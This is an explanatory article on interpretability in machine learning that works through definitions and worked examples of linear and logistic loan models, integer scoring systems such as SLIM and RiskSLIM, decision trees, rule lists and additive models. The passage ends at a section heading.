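# Interpretability in machine learning: understanding why a model made a decision, and why this comes in degrees

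## What does it mean to understand why a model made a decision?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives its outputs. A bank that turns down a loan application because of a computer-generated score can usually report the score, but understanding the score means knowing which facts about the applicant went into it, how heavily each one counted, and how the model combined them. Some models are simple enough for anyone to work this out by hand, but for others, such as the large neural networks behind chatbots, even the engineers who built them have only partial answers.

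Researchers disagree about what "interpretability" should mean. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. Ten years later, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still lists the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

### Features, weights and training

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class, such as "refuse" or "approve", "cat" or "dog". It receives a case as a list of features, each of them one item of information. It also contains weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each feature counts. A toy version of a lender's model might look like this:

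score = 50 + 3 × (average age of accounts in years) − 12 × (late payments) − 0.5 × (debt ratio in percent)

Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant whose accounts are four years old on average, with two late payments and a debt ratio of 40 percent, scores 50 + 12 − 24 − 20 = 18, so the lender refuses. The weights are invented, but Lipton lists all three features among the inputs to the credit models of FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO fits these models with logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum.

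Developers collect past cases with known outcomes, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. In training, an algorithm searches for the weights that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to those outcomes. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of predicting a salary from age and years of schooling. A linear model for this needs mainly two numbers, one to multiply each feature, and a computer may find good values in less than a second. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, and most of them multiply the results of earlier calculations rather than recognisable facts about the case.

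Developers then test the trained model on cases they held back, and the share it gets right is its accuracy on new cases. Lipton points out that the held-back cases typically come from a random split of the same collection as the training cases, so high accuracy on them does not guarantee high accuracy on cases of a different kind. Accuracy is also calculated only from the predictions and the right answers, so two models can have the same accuracy and work in entirely different ways inside.

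The word "parameters" causes a lot of confusion because specialists use it for the numbers that training fixes, chiefly the weights, while popular accounts often use it for the features. TechTarget's *How to ensure interpretability in machine learning models*, a trade-press guide, uses it both ways. It calls facts about the input "the parameters the model considers", and later describes models with "trillions of parameters", which can only be weights. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates the two by writing a model as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The toy lender applies the same $\theta$ to each applicant's own $x$, so understanding one refusal means seeing what a fixed set of weights did with one particular $x$.

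A model's decisions are harder to understand when its inputs are images. TechTarget gives the example of a model that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its user would like to know whether the sorting depends on the overall colour of a picture or on something more specific, such as a black dot where a dog's snout might be. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Rudner and Toner think "black box", a common name for such models, is not quite right, because researchers know the mathematical operations and can easily look at the weights. Researchers lack a link between those numbers and concepts like muzzle or snow, which are the terms a user wants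 in an explanation.

### Three questions inside one "why"

TechTarget's guide also warns that even with highly interpretable models, it is often impossible to know with certainty why a model makes a decision. We know the toy lender's whole calculation, including the score of 18 and the cut-off of 30, so the warning looks plainly false there. But an applicant who has seen the calculation might still ask why a late payment lowers her score by 12 points rather than 5, or whether two late payments really make her a bad risk.

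The question "why this decision?" can be about what the model computed on this input, why training produced this model, or whether the model matches the world. The answers can differ greatly, as in a medical case that Lipton takes from work by Caruana and colleagues. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, which a person who can read the model can see. Training produced this pattern because the asthma patients in the data had died less often, owing to more aggressive treatment. The model alone couldn't reveal that reason; finding it required knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics. The model matched the world for past patients under the care they got, but it was dangerous as a guide to who needs care. If a hospital used it for triage, asthmatics would get less aggressive treatment, and the pattern would no longer hold.

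Interpretability is mainly about what the model computed. This is the only one of these questions we can answer from the model and the input alone. The others tend to depend on it, since a doctor who had never noticed the odd effect of asthma would have had no reason to ask where it came from. American credit law has a similar focus. In the passage Broniatowski quotes, Regulation B requires a creditor who refuses an application to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", whether or not they were good factors to use.

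Questions about training are much harder to answer fully. Rudner and Toner hold that full understanding of a system would include how the data and the learning algorithm shaped it, and whether different training conditions could have produced a different model. By that standard, we only partly understand even the toy lender's model, because its formula doesn't show which borrowers' data it was trained on.

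*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives grounds for thinking the decision good, but need not describe how it was reached. A lender who tells an applicant that people with late payments default more often is offering a justification. This is a claim about borrowers, though it is easy to mistake for one about the model's computation, and it could be true even if the lender's model had no feature for late payments.

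### Causes, predictions and parts

Miller, following Biran and Cotton, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This degree varies between models, and it also depends on the observer. *The Standard Interpretable Model* treats the problem as finding the parameters that minimise error, subject to the condition that $f$ is "interpretable" for $h$, where $h$ is whoever has to understand it. Minimising error is ordinary mathematics, but nobody has managed to write down the condition in general form. One difficulty is that $h$ could be a statistician or a loan applicant, who need not find the same model interpretable.

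Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much of the cause an observer has to understand. Miller reports that people rarely, if ever, expect a complete cause; they pick out one or two causes and treat those as the explanation. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, counts a model as fully interpretable only if an observer understands the full set of causes of an output. "You had two late payments" might satisfy the everyday standard, but Mittelstadt's would require the whole sum.

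Other definitions are based on prediction instead of causes. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a looser version, the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result, and presents it alongside Miller's definition as though the two were much the same. Prediction is appealing because it can be measured. Kim and colleagues asked four people to assign new animal photographs to groups, and recorded how often they were right and how long they took. The participants got 87.5 percent right when shown selected typical and atypical examples of each group, and 56 percent when shown all the raw images. Four people are far too few to establish much about the method, but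 the exercise shows how a vague term like interpretability can be measured by accuracy and speed.

However, people can predict a model's decision without knowing what caused it. TechTarget describes users who can predict that a sorter will label yellow-coated cats as dogs because they have noticed the pattern. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand (2021)* partly addresses this problem by saying that people understand a model's rules if they can use the rules they have inferred to predict its output correctly. Its standard example is a linear classifier, whose output a user can work out for arbitrary inputs. Knowing only how the sorter labels yellow-coated cats falls well short of this standard.

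A person can predict a model's output without understanding how the model works. If a model detects cats in photographs and is right 99 percent of the time, a person can predict its output almost perfectly by checking each photograph for a cat, and will learn nothing about how the model does it. This works better the more accurate the model is. Prediction is good evidence of understanding mainly where plausible rules disagree, as with a photograph of a husky in the snow, which a model might label "husky" if it relies on the animal's features and "wolf" if it relies on the snow. It therefore seems best to treat the cause of the output as what we are trying to understand, and prediction as one way to test whether someone has understood it.

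Lipton distinguishes at least three senses in which a model can be "transparent". The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The toy lender's model meets this standard easily. People can disagree about how long is reasonable, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. Some people regard linear models and decision trees (models that reach their output through a series of questions) as interpretable by nature, but a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep decision tree can be harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

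Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A model small enough to simulate can still fail this requirement if its features are anonymous or so heavily processed that they mean nothing to the reader. Even when the features are meaningful, their weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weakened immunity. A reader who sees a positive weight and concludes that vaccination raises the risk has misinterpreted it.

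Lipton's remaining sense of transparency, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency concerns why training produced the model, whereas simulatability and decomposability concern what the model computed. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

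Gambhir and colleagues instead use interpretability to refer to a model's structure and explainability to refer to its scientific content, meaning the possibility of matching its parts to what a field already knows. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its true value or is simply 1, because the form of the equation stays the same. Cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple empirical curves whose parameters they understand completely, but they cannot say why the curves have the shape they do, so these models are interpretable but so far unexplained. Gambhir and colleagues hold that the reverse does not really occur, since a scientist has to identify some part or behaviour of a model before connecting it to existing knowledge.

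### Explainability and auditability

"Explainability" has almost the opposite meaning elsewhere. In the NIST report, Broniatowski gives the example of a car whose "check engine" light comes on. In his terms, the explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Going by the definitions in their physics review, Gambhir and colleagues would classify the account of the internal programming as interpretability, because it describes how the system reached its output.

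Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, as do Rudner and Toner. TechTarget uses "explainability" to mean the ability to predict a model's outputs without seeing its internals, which is close to what Kim and colleagues call interpretability. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) object to using the words interchangeably. They propose that interpretability is a passive property of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer, while explainability covers active steps to clarify how the model works.

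Here, interpretability means the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives its outputs, primarily in terms of its computation. If a separate method produces an account of the model's decisions after training, we call that account a post-hoc explanation, even if the method's inventors call it something else. We avoid the term "explainability" because it has too many meanings to be of much use. We distinguish reading a model from reading an explanation of it because, as *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out, explanations are simplifications, often simplified versions of the original model, and so they can be wrong about it. Reading the toy lender's formula avoids this risk because the formula is the model.

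TechTarget defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct the exact path to one decision. Its example is a system that catches drivers running red lights. To charge a driver, the operator would need the licence plate, the time the car entered the intersection and the time the light changed. Much of this is record-keeping, which Mittelstadt calls traceability. Without the right data, nobody can compute an explanation afterwards. But records do not amount to understanding. An engineer could log every multiplication inside a neural network as it labels a photograph, replay the log and get the same label every time, and still not know whether snow in the photograph affected the label.

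### The whole model and the single decision

TechTarget also says that interpretability concerns a model's general strategy, while auditability concerns single decisions. This seems inconsistent with its own definition of interpretability as understanding why a model makes a given decision. Most researchers use one word for both, and distinguish global understanding of the whole model from local understanding of a single decision. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) says that the technical documentation and user manuals that the proposed European AI Act required for high-risk systems serve global understanding. Its example of a local question is a person asking why an algorithm generated their risk score, and a refused applicant usually wants this kind of understanding.

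With the toy lender, understanding one decision hardly differs from understanding the whole model, because anyone who knows the formula can apply it to any applicant. The difference is larger for a big decision tree, which may contain thousands of questions, while any one case passes through perhaps a dozen. A person can follow those dozen and understand one refusal quite well without knowing how the tree treats everybody else. Mittelstadt also allows for intermediate forms. Somebody might understand one component of a large model, such as a single weight or a single split in a tree. A local account may also be good enough if it identifies one critically influential feature value and leaves out the other steps.

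*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the relation between global and local understanding is not always evident, so one can't always assume that global understanding brings local understanding with it and that only the step from local to global is difficult. The paper measures interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer precise questions about a model. One such question is which features make up the smallest set that is enough to fix the outcome. Take an applicant to the toy lender with nine late payments. If no applicant's accounts average more than 25 years, those late payments force a refusal whatever the other features are, so one feature is enough for this applicant. Settling the outcome for every possible applicant takes all three features. Anyone can check this by hand with three features, but for linear models in general, finding the smallest set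 that works for every case is a harder computational problem than finding the smallest set for one case, even though a linear model is the textbook example of a model that people can read.

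## How can a user see how much each input counts?

With a linear model, a user can work out how much an input counted by multiplying its value by its weight. The toy lender's applicant lost 24 points because she had two late payments at 12 points each. But 24 points means little to anyone who doesn't know the lender's cut-off. Lenders and hospitals often want a probability instead, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Logistic regression is the standard way to turn a weighted sum into a probability.

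### From a weighted sum to a refusal

A weighted sum can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression therefore treats the sum as the logarithm of the odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a risk of 50 percent means odds of 1, and a risk of 75 percent means odds of 3. Log-odds of zero mean a risk of 50 percent, and negative log-odds mean a lower risk.

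An invented loan model of this kind might be:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.05 × (debt-to-income ratio in percent) + 0.6 × (late payments) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

A high total is now bad news, unlike in the toy lender's model. Take an applicant with a debt ratio of 40 percent, two late payments and five years in her job:

| Part of the sum | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
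| Starting value | | | −3.0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 40 | 0.05 | +2.0 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Years in job | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds of default | | | −0.3 |

The logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, turns log-odds $s$ into a probability $p$. For this applicant the odds are $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74, so the risk is 0.74/1.74, about 43 percent. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is 40 percent or more, so it refuses her. That threshold comes from the lender's policy rather than from training, so the policy is part of the reason for her refusal. A lender that accepted risks of up to 45 percent would approve her with the same contributions.

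The last column of the table shows how much each input counted. Her debt ratio raised her log-odds the most, her late payments raised them somewhat less, and her years in the job lowered them a little. These contributions are relative to someone who has zero on every feature, and their order can change with a different baseline, such as the average applicant.

Each late payment adds 0.6 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.82. Statisticians call this number an odds ratio. It is the same for every applicant, whatever their other features. Each extra year in the job multiplies the odds by about 0.90.

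Each late payment multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the number of percentage points it adds to the risk depends on how high the risk already was. A third late payment would raise our applicant's risk from 43 to 57 percent. For somebody with a debt ratio of 10 percent, no late payments and ten years in the job, one late payment would raise the risk from 2.9 to 5.2 percent.

*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) lists several properties that make linear models easy to grasp. Each weight has a plain meaning, the contributions add up, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. The model is also easy to picture because its graph is a flat surface. These properties hold for the log-odds in a logistic model, but none holds exactly for the probability, which follows an S-shaped curve. Users should therefore compare inputs in log-odds or odds and convert to a probability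 only at the end.

### How people misread weights

A weight gives the effect of one unit of a feature, so ranking features by weight can mislead when their units differ. The weight for late payments is 0.6, twelve times the debt ratio's 0.05, but one late payment is a much bigger change than one percentage point of debt. If the lender writes the ratio as a fraction, 0.40 instead of 40, its weight becomes 5.0 and the debt ratio looks like the most important feature by far. Its contribution is still 2.0, and no decision changes.

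To compare features fairly, a user has to know how much they vary. If most applicants have debt ratios between 10 and 50 percent, moving from the bottom of that range to the top adds 2.0 to the log-odds, about as much as three late payments. The lender can safely convert a finished model to different units, but changing the units before training can produce a different model, because some training methods penalise large weights.

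Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose the lender buys a second credit report that also counts late payments, and the two counts are the same for every past borrower. Training could then divide the weight of 0.6 between them in any way, because only the total affects the predictions for those borrowers. The table shows some possible divisions, with the debt ratio and years in the job as before.

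| Weight on first count | Weight on second count | Risk if both counts are 2 | Risk if the counts are 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 43% | 29% |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 43% | 62% |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 43% | 13% |

The past data give no reason to prefer any of these models. Someone who saw only the last one might conclude that late payments on the first report make people safer borrowers. The models also disagree badly about a new applicant whose two counts differ, and two of them would approve her. Real features are rarely exact copies, so training usually settles on one way to divide the weight between them, but small accidents in the data may determine which. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) found that groups of redundant features in real data sets led to several equally good solutions. Users can guard against this by adding up the contributions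 of closely related features and reading them as one. In the table, the contributions of the two counts add up to 1.2 for every past borrower with two late payments, whichever model the lender uses.

Even a stable weight in sensible units describes the model, and need not describe the world. For example, *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) demonstrates its method by fitting a scorecard to data on 150,000 borrowers. The card predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. It adds 9 points for any previous delinquency, 10 times the share of available credit in use, and 1 point for having eight or more credit lines and loans. It subtracts 2 points for being 52 or older and 1 point for having a real estate loan.

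A 40-year-old with a past delinquency, a tenth of her credit in use and only a few accounts scores 10, which means a predicted risk of 14.0 percent. With a mortgage she would score 9, and her predicted risk would be 2.8 percent. The drop is so steep because all totals of 9 or less share one risk estimate. People with mortgages had probably already passed a bank's checks or had steadier incomes, so a borrower who took out a mortgage to improve her score would probably be no better able to pay.

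Lipton describes people exploiting this gap between score and risk. They can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. Their score then changes as the weight implies, but they are no more able to repay. If enough people do this, the feature may stop being predictive. Some associations are causal, as with smoking and lung cancer, but finding out which ones requires evidence from outside the model.

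Lipton treats the fragility of weights as a reason to doubt that linear models are as interpretable as people assume. Räz accepts that the problem is real but thinks it affects what we can understand about the world with a model, while leaving our understanding of the model itself intact. He seems right. A user who sees a weight of −0.2 on late payments has read the model correctly, since it does give lower risks to people with more late payments on the first report. The user would go wrong by then treating the weight as a fact about borrowers.

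### Scores that fit on a card

Weights such as 0.05 and −0.1 are awkward to use without a calculator, so people who make decisions at a desk or bedside have long preferred scoring systems. These are linear models with few features and small whole-number weights, or points. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces them back at least to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, whose parole scores in the 1920s ran from 0 to 21. Another scoring system, CHADS<sub>2</sub>, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Its name summarizes the scoring: one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two for a previous stroke.

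A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS<sub>2</sub>. Other developers fit a logistic regression and round the weights, which can introduce errors. In the loan model, rounding to the nearest whole number gives weights of 0 for the debt ratio, 1 for late payments and 0 for years in the job. Our applicant's predicted risk drops from 43 to 27 percent, so the lender approves her.

Multiplying everything by 20 before rounding works much better here. The lender adds the debt ratio to 12 times the late payments, subtracts twice the years in the job, and refuses anyone with 52 points or more. Our applicant has 40 + 24 − 10 = 54 points. For whole-number inputs, this rule gives the same decisions as the original model. To recover the probability, the lender has to subtract 60 from the points and divide by 20 before applying the logistic function. Using the undivided total of −6 would wrongly give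 a risk of about 0.2 percent.

The invented weights are easy to turn into whole numbers because they are all multiples of 0.05. Liu and colleagues give the example of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.47, which have no obvious multiplier, and different multipliers lead to different rounding. Ustun and Rudin tested common rounding methods on six data sets, and some results were very poor. On telephone marketing data, plain rounding turned every weight into zero, so the model gave every customer the same 11.9 percent chance of opening an account. About 11.3 percent of customers did open one, so this useless model had the smallest gap between predicted and observed risk of any method on the training data. On census data, scaling up the weights before rounding, without reversing the scaling afterwards, left an average gap of 19.5 percentage points on held-back cases, compared with 2.6 for the best available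 whole-number method.

That method belongs to a family that looks for good whole numbers directly. The original version is SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model, which Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, describe as the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[y_i\lambda^{T}x_i\le 0\right] + C_0\lVert\lambda\rVert_0 + \epsilon\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$$

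Here $\lambda$ is the list of points, which must be whole numbers in a range such as −10 to 10. The first term is the share of the $N$ training cases that the score gets wrong. The second adds $C_0$ for each feature used. If $C_0$ is 0.01, a feature stays on the card only if it raises training accuracy by at least one percentage point. The last term is too small to affect accuracy and only breaks ties, so that points of 1 and 1 are chosen over 2 and 2 when both give the same decisions.

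This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Software solves it by dividing the possible scorecards into groups and calculating a limit on how good any card in each group could be. It discards a group when that limit is worse than the best card found so far. If it discards every other card, it has proved that no better one exists under the stated conditions. In the worst case this takes impossibly long. Ustun and Rudin got accurate scores within ten minutes on each of their eight test data sets, and proved that no better card existed for four of them.

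Users can also add conditions of their own. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a screening score for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They asked for at most five features and a false alarm rate of no more than 20 percent, and the points had to agree with known risk factors, so that high blood pressure could not lower the score. From the records of 1,922 patients, SLIM produced this:

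| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |
| **Predict sleep apnea if the total is above 1** | |

Among patients held back for testing, the score caught 61.4 percent of those with sleep apnea and wrongly flagged 20.9 percent of those without it, slightly over the limit. Only two of the eight other methods could meet all the doctors' conditions, and they caught 29.3 and 44.2 percent of those with sleep apnea.

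Ustun and Rudin argue that small whole numbers help because people can hold only a few items in mind and are poor at judging how three or more variables act together. With points of 4, 2 and −6, a doctor can quickly see that being female outweighs hypertension but not hypertension and age combined. She can also try the score on typical patients without a computer. Liu and colleagues add that a short sum makes it easier to check for mistakes and to see what would have changed the result.

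Even so, people can misread a five-line card. By trying out cases, the doctors arrived at a rule in words that flags a man if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has a body mass index of at least 30, and flags a woman if her index is at least 40 and she either is 60 or over or has hypertension. The rule for men is correct. But a woman of 60 or over with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the card flags her whatever her weight, while the rule in words leaves her out if her index is below 40. Anyone can find the error with a few additions, which is an advantage of having the model on a card, but the paper prints the rule without noting the error.

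SLIM gives only a yes or no. Its successor RiskSLIM, from *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, replaces the count of errors with a measure that penalises confident wrong probabilities, so that each total corresponds to a risk. One result is 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in intensive care from a patient's history and five patterns in a recording of brain activity. One pattern is worth two points, and the history and the other patterns are worth one each. A total of 1 means a risk of 12 percent, 2 means 27 percent, 3 means 50 percent and 4 means 73 percent. The risk is the logistic function of the total minus a constant, so each point multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.

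Hospitals can use these totals to decide how long to monitor a patient. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) report the recommended minimum as one hour for a score of 0, twelve hours for 1 and a full day for 2 or more. They applied the score to routine recordings of 20 to 30 minutes, although it was designed for much longer, continuous ones. Seizures followed 26 of the 218 recordings with a score of 1, almost exactly the predicted 12 percent. Seizures also followed all five recordings with scores of 4 or more, but five is too few to check the predictions for those scores.

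RiskSLIM is slow. With a limit of 20 minutes, it proved its score was the best possible on two of Ustun and Rudin's six data sets. On one for detecting spam, the quantity it was minimising could still have been up to 28 percent lower. FasterRisk doesn't prove that its scores are the best possible, but it finds good ones within minutes. It tries many multipliers and keeps track of each so that it can calculate the probabilities correctly.

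Other successors change what counts as a good score. Chi and Birbil's method weighs correct warnings against false alarms according to the lender's threshold, so at 10 percent, nine false alarms cancel out one correct warning. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) focuses on ranking high-risk cases above low-risk ones and limits the number of questions a user must answer. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds the card from simple threshold rules, such as whether a patient is over a certain age. SLIM is still used too. For example, Singh and Castillo use it in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies the score that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending.

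A reader comparing these cards has to check the units again, because a point on one card may not equal a point on another. RiskSLIM and FasterRisk both produced scores for breast cancer from the same mammography data. An irregular shape is worth 1 point on the RiskSLIM card and 4 on one of the FasterRisk cards. But each RiskSLIM point multiplies the odds of cancer by about 2.7, while each point on that FasterRisk card multiplies them by about 1.36. An irregular shape therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on one card and 3.4 on the other, a much smaller difference than the points suggest.

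## How can a user see how a model combines its inputs?

In a weighted sum, each feature has the same effect on the score whatever the other features are. Real risks often don't work like that. Suppose a lender has records of 400 past borrowers, 100 in each cell of this table, and the percentages show how many defaulted:

| | Fewer than two late payments | Two or more late payments |
|---|---|---|
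| Debt ratio under 35% | 10% | 10% |
| Debt ratio 35% or more | 10% | 40% |

Late payments don't affect the risk for people with little debt, but they quadruple it for people with a lot of debt. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

An additive model's score is a sum of functions, each of one feature. Here it would predict a risk of $b + f(\text{debt}) + g(\text{late payments})$. If we subtract the left column from the right, $b$ and $f$ cancel, so the model has to predict the same difference in both rows. But the real difference is 10 − 10 = 0 points in the top row and 40 − 10 = 30 points in the bottom row, so no additive model of risk can fit the table. The additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 2.5, 17.5, 17.5 and 32.5 percent, which is wrong by 7.5 points in every cell.

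Some interactions disappear on a different scale. In a logistic regression, a late payment adds more percentage points to a high risk than to a low one, but it always adds the same amount to the log-odds. The interaction in this table remains on the log-odds scale. The log-odds are about −2.20 in three cells and −0.41 in the fourth, so late payments still add nothing in one row and 1.79 in the other. A model that fits this table has to represent the combination of debt and late payments in some way, and a user has to be able to find that representation to see how the model combines the two.

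### Decision trees

A decision tree divides the cases into smaller and smaller groups. The standard method, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), tries every feature and every cut-off, and chooses the split that leaves the groups least mixed. One common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of defaulters in a group. Splitting the 400 borrowers by debt gives one group with 10 percent defaulters and another with 25 percent, which lowers the average impurity from 0.289 to 0.278.

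The algorithm then does the same within each group. Among borrowers with high debt, splitting by late payments separates those with a 10 percent risk from those with a 40 percent risk. Among borrowers with low debt, the same split doesn't separate higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones, so the algorithm stops splitting that group. The finished tree has two tests and three end points, called leaves.

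A user reads the tree by following one case down it. The applicant from the logistic model example had a debt ratio of 40 percent and two late payments, so she reaches the leaf with a risk of 40 percent, and the lender refuses her. An applicant with a debt ratio of 20 percent reaches a leaf after one test, so the model never uses her late payments. The interaction between debt ratio and late payments is easy to see because late payments appear on only one branch.

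With real data, CART can keep splitting until the leaves hold only a few cases each and reflect accidents in the records. Developers therefore prune the tree by removing branches that do little to reduce errors. Even so, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, warn that trees become large and cumbersome when there are many features, although a user can still trace each decision from root to leaf. (Some tests on the path may have made no difference to the decision.)

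CART is also greedy, meaning it chooses the best next split without looking further ahead. If the risk were 40 percent for borrowers with exactly one of the two problems and 10 percent for everyone else, splitting on either feature alone would give two groups with a risk of 25 percent each. A greedy algorithm would therefore find no useful first split, even though two levels of splits would fit the data perfectly.

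### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give an example that predicts whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
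2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The list predicts that a 22-year-old with two prior offences will reoffend but that a 30-year-old with the same record will not, so age and record interact. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences fits both rule 1 and rule 3. Both rules make the same prediction, but their order determines which one counts as the reason. When rules make different predictions, their order can also change the outcome, so a user needs to read each rule together with the ones above it.

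Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree and vice versa, and older methods built both greedily. Angelino and colleagues' CORELS algorithm instead searches for the best list as a whole, minimising the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. Like the SLIM method for scorecards, it discards whole groups of candidates at once, in this case all lists that begin with the same rules. Because the first matching rule decides, later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the errors and penalties from the opening rules already add up to more than the total for the best complete list found so far, CORELS can drop every list that begins with them. When two openings contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one.

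On data sets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof applies to the training data, the chosen penalty and the candidate rules, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will be the most accurate on new cases.

### One curve per feature

Trees and rule lists are awkward for gradual effects. If a risk climbs steadily with age, a tree needs one split on age after another to follow it, and these may be scattered over several branches. A generalised additive model, or GAM, has a curve for each feature instead:

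$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $E[y]$ is the probability of a yes, and $g$ converts it to log-odds. $\beta_0$ is the starting value, and $f_1$ to $f_p$ are the curves. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To read a GAM, a user finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each graph, reads off the height of the curve, which is that feature's contribution, and adds up the heights. Unlike a weight, a curve can show that both very low and very high values of a feature are dangerous.

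The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s. They used smooth curves called splines and fitted them by backfitting. This procedure goes through the features repeatedly, holding the other curves fixed each time and refitting one feature's curve to whatever the others leave unexplained (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*). According to *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), software can now fit splines by maximising a penalised likelihood, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises curves that bend too much.

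Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, build up their curves more gradually. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML*. Training begins with the same log-odds for every case, based on the overall rate in the data. The algorithm then fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the score. Each later tree uses the next feature in rotation. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) uses trees with at most three leaves, adds 1 percent of each tree's output, and allows up to 5,000 rounds, stopping early if 50 rounds in a row bring no improvement on held-back cases.

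Since each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for that feature add up to one staircase-shaped curve. Training on the features in turn also matters when they are correlated. If the lender had two identical counts of late payments, the EBM would divide the effect roughly equally between them instead of assigning it all to whichever came first.

The software then shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and adjusts the starting value to compensate. Without this step, someone could raise one curve by 1 and lower another by 1, changing both contributions for every applicant without changing any prediction.

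*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that one can convert a GAM whose curves are staircases into an equivalent tree with at most one level per feature, in which a test can have many branches. But with five features and ten steps per curve, that tree could have 100,000 leaves, so the model is far easier to read as five graphs.

### Adding pairs of features

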